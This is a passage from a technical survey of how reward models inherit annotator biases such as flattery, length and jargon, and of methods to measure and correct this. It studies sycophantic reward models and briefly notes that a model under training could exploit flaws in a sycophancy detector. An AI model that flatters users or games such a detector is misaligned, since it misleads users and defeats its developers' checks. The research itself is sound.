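where α is a small tolerance. Their concern was decisions about people, such as loans. A lender could give everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying. The predictions would be calibrated for the neighbourhood but would treat its most reliable borrowers as average.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee calibration for every sufficiently large group that a chosen kind of computation can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. For a reward model, one such group might be the pairs in which A is longer, contains a list and agrees with a user who asked about health. Guaranteeing calibration for every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions. In the paper's simplest analysis, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups,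 but halving α, the allowed calibration error, multiplies the number of labels by 64.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods require developers to name the groups by hand, which they often struggle to do. The paper's own algorithm was designed to overcome this and other obstacles, and hundreds of production models at Meta now use it. An automatic search could find errors tied to a feature that nobody suspected.

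These methods still find only departures from the recorded outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish biases already in the data from biases that the analysis introduces, and address only the latter. For a reward model, the "true probability" in the formula is the probability that annotators choose A. Any model that reproduces this probability for every pair, including the model that prefers flattery, is multicalibrated for any collection of groups.

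### Calibration across values

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, apply multicalibration to groups of labels that reflect different values. They form the groups from annotators' written reasons, from an established list of values or from annotators' demographics. For comparisons, their model learns scores that depend on the value group, and applies temperature scaling with a separate temperature u for each group:

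P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] / u)

A higher u suits a group whose choices are harder to predict.

They tested the method on the HH-RLHF comparisons, using another team's annotations that link the pairs to broad human values. For each group, they plotted observed frequencies against predictions and fitted a line, which ideally has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope averaged 1.00 across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A baseline that ignored values averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it was underconfident overall and its calibration varied more between groups. Accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%.

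A model that is well calibrated for one set of groups may not be for another. On a dataset of moral judgements, Parappan and Henao trained a model with three groups based on annotators' reasons and tested it on groups from a standard list of ten human values. It was well calibrated for the values that were common in the data but not for the rare ones.

The method can keep a majority's values from overriding a minority's, but it compares the model's predictions for each group with that group's own labels. If a group's labels also favor flattery, a model that predicts those labels correctly will still pass the test.

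### When the mix of comparisons changes

Errors that cancel out in one set of comparisons may not cancel out in another. The original model in the table is calibrated overall because A is longer in half the pairs. If A were longer in 90% of them, annotators would choose A 78% of the time, while the model would still predict 70%.

To save money, a developer may use active learning, which means asking for labels only on the comparisons that should improve the reward model most. This changes the mix of comparisons, so an AI judge that stands in for human annotators may not match them on the chosen pairs, even if it did on a reference set. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem.

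Let δ be the judge's probability of choosing A minus the human probability, and let X be the difference between the two responses on some feature. The fitted reward moves away from human preferences if the average of δX over the chosen pairs is not zero. This average is

average of δX over chosen pairs = average of δX over reference pairs + average of (w − 1)δX over reference pairs

where w is how many times more common a pair is among the chosen pairs than in the reference set. Calibration on the reference set means that δ averages zero among pairs with the same prediction, but δX may not. In the table, if a judge gave the original model's predictions and the annotators were the human standard, δ would be −0.1 when A is longer and +0.1 when A is shorter. With X equal to 1 for a longer A and −1 for a shorter A, δX would average −0.1, although the judge is calibrated overall. Even when the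 reference average is zero, the choice of pairs can make the last term large.

Du and colleagues compared methods of choosing pairs on Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges. A method that accounted for the judges' biases produced a reward that led to a policy closer to a human reference. Its average loss was 29% lower than that of a similar method that ignored the biases when choosing pairs. Accuracy on held-out human votes barely changed, at 58.27% compared with 58.21%. The experiment does not directly measure how much calibration worsened on the chosen pairs, and it uses human votes as the standard, so any bias in those votes remains.

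Optimising a language model makes it write responses unlike those in the original test. A developer can collect new labels on these responses and measure calibration again. This may expose errors that the first test missed, but not a bias that the new annotators share with the old ones.

### Asking better-informed judges

The most direct source of outside information is people who know more or can take more care. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how lay people and clinically trained raters judged emotional support. They had GPT-5.6, in the role of either a friend or a therapist, answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. One behaviour they studied was endorsement, such as agreeing with the user about who was to blame.

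Two clinically trained raters each assessed 60 responses. Lay people checked for the same behaviours in a larger set that included these responses, with about three people rating each one. The lay majority detected endorsement in only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. With so few instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

Responses written as a friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than those written as a therapist. Yet lay people rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. If they had chosen between the responses directly, their choices might have split almost evenly, and a reward model calibrated to those choices would score the two nearly equally despite the difference in endorsement. This is plausible, but the study collected ratings, not comparison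 labels.

Using experts as the reference assumes that they are right, or at least closer to the target. The two trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 on whether a response was soothing. They also judged whether a response contained endorsement, not whether the endorsement was a mistake, and Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate.

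*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also compared experts with crowdworkers and found that the experts were more consistent. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A conversation counts towards the 48% even if only one crowdworker dissented, so the figure overstates how often a majority would be wrong.

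Outside judgement can also address a narrower question, such as whether the user's claim is valid, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded separately. Splitting the comparisons by validity gives a standard for which response should win, which splitting them by length does not. When the user is wrong, a careful judge should prefer the correction, other things being equal, so a 59% win rate for agreement is suspicious even if the reward model predicts exactly 59%.

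Their AI grader usually agreed with three human graders, who had discussed their disagreements before finalising their labels. In a further test on 99 difficult or illustrative cases, it matched the settled judgement of five experts 93% of the time. Discussion may remove careless mistakes, but it can also make the reference labels look more certain than independent judgements would.

The test mainly requires expert time, and smaller biases require more of it. In the flattery example, 50 expert judgements would probably be enough, because the gap of 29 percentage points is more than four times the typical chance error. For a bias of 3 points to be even twice the chance error, the test would need about 1,000 judgements in each slice.

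### Known answers and controlled changes

Tests that use questions with verifiable answers take less work, because one answer key can test any number of models. They are suitable if correctness should decide the comparison, but they reveal little about bias in judging tone or advice unless a bias on factual questions carries over to other subjects.

Counting correct choices can miss a bias even on factual questions. Suppose careful judges prefer the right answer 95% of the time, and a bias towards flattery lowers the log-odds of that choice by 1.2, as before. Annotators then choose the right answer 85% of the time, but a reward model calibrated to their choices still ranks it first in every pair, so the model's accuracy against the answer key is 100%. A more sensitive test compares the right answer's lead in score with and without a mistaken opinion from the user. In this example, adding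 the opinion would reduce the lead by 1.2.

Rewriting a response to change one feature, as in the rewrite-twice method, works on questions without a known answer, but it assumes that the rewriter changed nothing else that matters. It measures how the feature affects the score, and this effect is a bias only if careful judges would not respond to the feature in the same way. Unless the feature is plainly irrelevant, people also have to judge the rewritten pairs. Testing five features with 100 pairs each, roughly the scale of Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, takes 1,500 judgements if three people judge each pair.

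A developer can also build a reward model from named features, so that the weight on each one is visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a model to the choices of Gemma, a language model that had judged responses by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles explicitly discourage sycophancy. Comparing the weight with the principles reveals the bias, which the labels alone would not show. The method depends on accurate grading of each feature, and it cannot reveal a bias towards a feature that is not on the list.

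### Separating bias from poor discrimination

A researcher with expert labels can also test whether annotators lean one way or simply have trouble telling good from bad. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes a method for content moderation at Facebook, where labelers decide whether a post is bullying and a policy expert provides the correct answer for a sample of posts. Simple error rates can mislead, because a group that posts many harmless birthday greetings will have a low false-alarm rate even if labelers treat its less obvious posts unfairly.

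The method, signal detection theory, comes from psychology. It assumes that each post gives the labeler an impression of some strength, and that the labeler reports bullying if the impression exceeds a threshold t. For harmless posts, the strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bullying, the curve has the same width but a mean of d′, called the separation. Then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

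false negative rate = Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The two error rates are enough to calculate t and d′. A low d′ means that labelers have trouble telling bullying from harmless posts, and a high t means that they need strong evidence before they report it.

Applying these formulas to the lay ratings in Chi and colleagues' study gives:

| Behaviour | Detected when present | Correctly marked absent | Separation d′ | Threshold t |
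|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing the user | 86% | 59% | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Offering another perspective | 67% | 80% | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% | 1.33 | 1.08 |

The separations are almost equal. Lay people seem to have distinguished endorsement about as well as soothing, but they needed more evidence before reporting endorsement. The samples are small, so the similarity may be partly due to chance.

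A higher threshold can be sensible for a behaviour that is rare. Bakalar and colleagues therefore calculate an implied threshold, which is the probability that a case exactly at the labeler's threshold really is positive:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + [(1 − φ)/φ] × e^(d′²/2 − td′))

Here φ is the share of cases that are positive. Across all the responses in Chi and colleagues' study, roughly 30% endorse the user's view and 87% are soothing. These rates imply thresholds of 43% for endorsement and 79% for soothing. By this measure, lay people were no stricter about endorsement than its rarity would justify. The calculation is rough because the researchers selected the test responses to include both high and low levels of endorsement.

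A developer could apply the same analysis to comparisons. Suppose annotators choose the flattering response in 80% of the pairs where experts prefer it and in 40% of the pairs where experts prefer the other response. Then d′ is 1.10 and the threshold t is 0.25. A threshold halfway between the two curves, at 0.55, would make both kinds of error equally common, so the lower threshold means these annotators lean towards flattery. Random mistakes that affected both kinds of pair equally would lower d′ but leave the threshold halfway between the curves.

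The method treats expert labels as the truth, so experts' mistakes distort the result. It also assumes only two bell curves, which fails if many cases are truly ambiguous. Low separation may mean that the task is hard or that labelers are careless, and the method cannot distinguish between these causes.

### How much label error would change the result?

Even without expert labels, a researcher can calculate how much bias would overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for scores that predict whether people in the criminal justice system will reoffend. Researchers usually test such scores against later arrests, but some people reoffend without being caught, and police may be more likely to catch members of one group.

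One of the scores, COMPAS, appeared calibrated across race because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed nobody was wrongly arrested and that arrests captured every offence by Black defendants. They acknowledge that both assumptions are implausible, but the hidden offences can also represent the extra share that police miss among white defendants.

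They tested calibration by predicting rearrest from the score and race, and counted the score as calibrated if race added no statistically significant information. They then relabelled a share α of the white defendants as reoffenders. The result depends on which defendants they relabelled, and the extreme cases are choosing the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring people without a new arrest.

If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail the test, depending on their scores. At about 7%, it would fail regardless of their scores. The researchers also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If just 3% of white offenders were hidden reoffenders, that score could be calibrated. Above 13%, it might underestimate their risk.

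Failing the test means that the difference between groups is statistically detectable, but it may still be small. In a second test that compared the groups at each score level, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail, but only if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. That is unlikely, and the analysis shows what label errors could do, not how common they are. Outside evidence can indicate which errors are plausible. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white people in the US are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

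Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance that annotators will choose response A in each of 1,000 pairs where A is longer, and they choose A in 700 of them. If a bias towards length accounts for 40 of those choices, careful judges would choose A in only 66% of the pairs. Chance typically moves this rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a test against the careful judges' labels would probably show that the model is overconfident, even though its predictions match the rate at which annotators chose A.

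Reversing a ranking can take a larger error. In the flattery example, annotators choose the correct response in 41 of every 100 pairs and the wrong one in 59, so the model ranks the wrong response higher. Bias reversed that ranking only if it caused more than 9 of the 59 wrong choices. Experts could review a random sample of the wrong choices to estimate how many they would change.

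## Can the bias be removed, and at what cost to calibration?

A developer who learns that annotators are biased can correct the reward model, but the corrected model will no longer match the annotators' labels. In the flattery example, careful judges choose the correct response 70% of the time and annotators 41%, so no single prediction can match both.

One way to correct the model is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every flattering response. The right amount here is 1.2, the size of the bias in log-odds. The table shows what happens with other amounts.

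| Amount subtracted | Predicted chance that the correct response wins | Gap from annotators | Gap from careful judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0 points | 29 points |
| 0.6 | 56% | 15 points | 14 points |
| 1.2 | 70% | 29 points | 0 points |
| 2.0 | 84% | 43 points | 14 points |

Each increase in the correction moves the reward model further from the annotators, so a calibration test on their labels always gives the best score to no correction. The test therefore can't establish that a correction of 1.2 is right or that 2.0 is too much. The developer has to choose the amount using other evidence, such as expert judgements of a sample of pairs.

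The trade-off applies only to bias that the labels contain. In the earlier bulleted-list example, annotators choose the list 60% of the time, careful judges have no preference, and one model exaggerates the bias by predicting 75%. Lowering the prediction to 60% improves calibration to the labels. Lowering it further to 50%, to match the careful judges, makes that calibration worse.

### Subtracting the effect of length

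Some corrections estimate the bias from the reward model's own scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the score of a response x as a sum of two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

Here r* is the corrected reward and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To separate them, the researchers assume that long and short responses are equally good on average. Any difference between their average scores must then come from the bonus.

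The simplest version of the method takes a large batch of scored responses and subtracts from each score the average score of responses of similar length. Suppose responses of about 500 characters average 1.0 and those of about 2,000 average 1.8. A 2,000-character response that scores 2.3 ranks above a 500-character one that scores 1.9, but after the subtraction they score 0.5 and 0.9, so the shorter one ranks higher. A more refined version fits a line through the scores of responses of similar length instead of averaging them, and gives the most weight to those closest in length. Neither version needs new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

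Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The most successful variant, which subtracted 0.001 points per character before applying the fitted line, raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.11 points. Four models got worse, but none by more than about a point. The fitted line alone cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02.

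They also used the corrected scores to choose training examples for two language models. This raised the models' win rates by about 9.5 and 7 percentage points compared with using the original scores. An AI judge decided the wins, and the win rates were adjusted for length, which favours a method that removes length bias.

The main weakness is the assumption about quality. If longer responses really are better on average, the method removes part of the reward for quality. In the example, the length bonus appears to be 0.8. If 0.3 of that reflected better content, the short response should lead by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Neither the scores nor the labels are enough to determine how much of the 0.8 to remove.

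Another problem is that the method pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose requests for essays get long responses with high scores, requests for single facts get short responses with low scores, and length doesn't affect the scores of responses to the same prompt. The method would find a bonus for length and subtract it, which would make the model favour shorter responses to every prompt.

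Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the method on five reward models. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four leading reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction. When they used the corrected scores for best-of-N selection, win rates on the general instructions fell in two cases and rose in two others, and one model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

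### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models that had favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did, rather than adjusting their scores afterwards. They found training pairs in which neither response had the feature they wanted to discourage, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, for example by filling a plain answer with technical terms. Each new pair had the original chosen response as the winner and the rewritten response as the loser. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, so that the training data would not become too unusual.

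On average, the models' disagreement with the majority of three human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | up 3.8 points, from 40.6% to 44.4% |
| Structure | up 4.7 points, from 12.6% to 17.3% |

The two increases are to be expected, given how the pairs were built. The added feature always appears in the losing response, so training discourages it whether or not people like it. This helped with jargon and vagueness, but the models had not overrated structure or sycophancy before retraining, so Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The human judgements needed to predict this overcorrection were available before the retraining. A developer could use such judgements to decide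 which features to discourage and when to stop.

Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, but that benchmark measures accuracy, not calibration. Calibration to the original labels would probably get worse. For example, suppose responses with jargon win 544 of 1,000 original pairs, and a developer adds 500 pairs in which the response with jargon always loses. A model that cannot distinguish the added pairs from the originals would predict that jargon wins 36% of the time, 18 points below the rate in the original labels.

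### Matching Chatbot Arena win rates

A reward model can also overrate the responses of a particular chatbot. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that several reward models gave unusually high scores to a version of Google's Gemma 2 chatbot with extra preference training. They correct this bias using the Elo ratings that Chatbot Arena calculates from users' votes.

The researchers had the overrated chatbot and a reference chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, answer 20,000 prompts, and then looked for the offset Δ that makes the reward model's average prediction match the users:

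average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) = win rate implied by the Elo ratings

Here s_O and s_R are the scores of the overrated chatbot's response and the reference chatbot's response. If the ratings implied a 40% win rate and the reward model predicted 75% for every pair, Δ would be −1.5. The researchers add Δ to the overrated chatbot's scores, label whichever response now scores higher as the winner, and train the reward model on these labels.

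Training with the offset raised the average accuracy of five reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark by 0.74 points. The largest gain was 1.6 points, for a Skywork model whose accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same responses without the offset made little difference, so the offset accounts for most of the gain. The reward model that had overrated the chatbot least became slightly less accurate.

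This method adjusts the predictions to match human votes. That should improve calibration to those votes, but it also keeps any bias the voters share. If voters reward a chatbot for flattery, its rating rises, and the corrected reward model should score it higher too. Arena voters slightly favoured responses that agreed inappropriately with the user, but Zhu and colleagues treat the votes as a stand-in for genuine human preference.

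The benchmark results are consistent with this concern. After the correction, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard level, which tests whether style and length mislead a model, fell by 1.2 to 2.3 points for three of the five reward models. Accuracy on the easy level rose for all five. A single offset per chatbot also cannot separate the different reasons a reward model overrates that chatbot.

### Penalising agreement

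Shapira and colleagues propose a correction with a more limited aim, which is to stop optimisation from making a language model more sycophantic than its base policy. Many policies would satisfy this condition. They choose the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce, so that the correction disturbs other behaviour as little as possible. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a user's false belief:

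λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting responses. If training would not increase agreement, m₁ is no larger than m₀ and the penalty is zero.

In the flattery example, every flattering response scores 0.35 higher than a correct one, so the penalty λ is 0.35 at any pressure. Subtracting it from the flattering responses' scores makes all the scores equal, and the share of flattering responses stays at the base policy's 10%. The penalty can also depend on the pressure. In the earlier case where 1% of flattering responses were exceptionally charming, the penalty would be zero at β = 1 but 1.08 at β = 5, when those few responses would otherwise dominate.

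A penalty of 0.35 removes less than a third of the bias of 1.2. The reward model then predicts that the correct response wins 50% of the time, well below the careful judges' rate. At a pressure of 1, the penalty leaves flattery at 10%, whereas labels from careful judges would have reduced it to 5%. But the developer does not need to know the size of the bias, because the penalty uses the base policy's behaviour as the standard. If the base policy is very sycophantic, the optimised model can remain so.

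The developer still needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses agree with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model or a small classifier to detect agreement, but a user's belief is often only implied, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others.

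They did not train a model with the correction. They cite an experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that this penalty does the least damage to other behaviour.

### Rewards built from named behaviours

If the reward is a weighted sum of named behaviours, a developer can change the weight on sycophancy directly. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a list of 329 behaviours based on Anthropic's principles for Claude and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A language model scores each response on every behaviour, and the researchers fit the weights to rankings of the responses.

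To measure sycophancy, the grader compares the response with others written to the same prompt without the user's opinion. It counts the response as sycophantic if adding the opinion changes the response's assessment. This avoids penalising a response that has good reasons to agree with the user.

The rankings came from three language models, so the biases were not human ones. The weight on sycophancy was positive with Gemma's rankings, near zero with Qwen's, and negative with GPT-OSS's. The researchers applied increasing penalties to sycophancy, used each reward to select the best response from a fixed set, and trained the language models on the selected responses. They then tested how each model rated a text on a five-point scale when a user said that they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This was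 true even for arguments, although the models were trained on poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

A developer can also restrict the weights while fitting them, so that good behaviours cannot have negative weights or bad ones positive weights. The researchers found that this version gave similar results. The restriction prevents the fitted reward from directly favouring sycophancy, but it does not recover the right penalty. Suppose careful judges would give flattery a weight of −0.85. If bias raises the fitted weight to +0.35, the restriction brings it down to zero. If a smaller bias raises it only to −0.35, the restriction leaves it unchanged.

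Leaving information out of the reward can block a bias altogether. In another experiment, the researchers altered the rankings to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this preference and passed it on to the language models trained with them. Rewards based on the named behaviours passed on much less of it, with or without restrictions on the weights. The list of behaviours includes treating people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. The method would work less well if other behaviours on the list correlated with stereotyped recommendations.

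Blocking a bias in this way may not change the expected calibration error. Suppose labelers prefer the stereotyped recommendation in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, but the reward model cannot identify it and predicts 50% for every pair. If the two recommendations appear in random order, the expected calibration error is zero, although the Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Measuring calibration separately for the stereotyped recommendations would show an error of 30 points.

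### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Reducing the reward for one feature can change others during optimisation. In a paper from May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution when another irrelevant feature shifts and true quality does not improve. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length:

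reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times for each value.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
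| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty left both at about their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

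The results are clear evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence of how it does so. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 0.04, so greater confidence may not explain most of the lost accuracy. The penalty may also have discouraged useful reasoning or detail.

A simplified model shows when a correction affects another feature. It assumes that the features follow bell curves among the base policy's responses and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the correction removes a reward of a for each standard deviation of length, then

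change in the other feature = −β × ρ × a

where β is the optimisation pressure and ρ is the correlation between length and the other feature among the base policy's responses. If they are uncorrelated, the correction has no effect on the other feature. Longer responses often contain more hedging, so length and confidence may have a negative correlation. With a correlation of −0.3, a pressure of 10 and a removed reward of 0.1, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, quality falls if the base policy's longer responses tend to be better.

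Penalising length could also favour responses that endorse a user's bad behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the prompt and the model. However, the length penalty did not increase sycophancy in the training experiment.

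These side effects depend on the base policy, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons cannot rule them out. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with one reward model, one correction, one test set and four base policies. The correction works with two of the policies, though with one of them it also shifts an irrelevant feature. It lowers true quality with the other two, and with one of those it also causes such a shift. Every test-set score, including calibration and agreement with the true reward, is the same for all four policies.

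A review of 30 published studies of bias corrections found that none reported enough to establish that a correction had removed a bias without changing other features of the responses. It recommends optimising at least two different base policies separately with the original and the corrected reward, then comparing the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the responses. This test would still miss a shift in any feature that nobody measured.

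### Changing the labels

Less biased labels would avoid the trade-off, because a reward model could be calibrated to them without reproducing the old bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people reward sycophancy more when they judge answers to their own prompts. If they are right, having someone else rate the responses would help.

Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the response that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. If the prompt's author holds the misconception and rates the responses, the agreeing response has an 80% chance of winning. If independent raters judge it instead and 30% of them share the misconception, its chance falls to about 56%, so it would still win most comparisons. If none of the raters held the misconception, its chance would be 45% and it would lose most of them.

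Separating the roles of user and rater would also not remove any preference for responses that seem kind or supportive. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater may favour such responses without sharing the user's belief. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers sometimes chose persuasive false answers even though they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

Better-informed raters could help with factual errors, much as a label that included health removed most of the disparity in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. The evidence on chatbots is less direct. Chi and colleagues showed that trained raters notice endorsement that lay people miss, but did not train a reward model on either group's judgements.

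Experts can disagree about what makes a response good. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses on mental health with the same instructions. Their agreement was low, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some were consistently stricter than others, and the researchers used interviews to trace this to incompatible approaches to treatment. A reward model trained on one psychiatrist's labels could be well calibrated and still reflect a view the other two reject.

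If new labels are too expensive, a developer can give some of the existing ones more weight. Counting every flattering pair ten times as much does not correct the bias, because the model still learns to predict the 41% rate at which annotators chose the correct response. To reach 70%, the developer has to count each label favouring the correct response e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as much as a label favouring flattery. This requires knowing which response is correct and how large the bias is. Jiang and Nachum's reweighting method gets this information from an assumption about fairness, and they developed it for labels on individual cases, not for comparisons between responses.

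Reweighting needs less outside information when the labels are unbiased but the model has learned a shortcut. In the earlier example, annotators always chose the more accurate response, which was the longer one in 70% of the pairs. If each pair in which the shorter response won counts 7/3 times as much, length no longer predicts the winner. A model that cannot judge accuracy then gives each response a 50% chance of winning, so padding a response no longer raises its score. But the longer response won 70% of the original comparisons, so the model's prediction for it is now 20 points too low.
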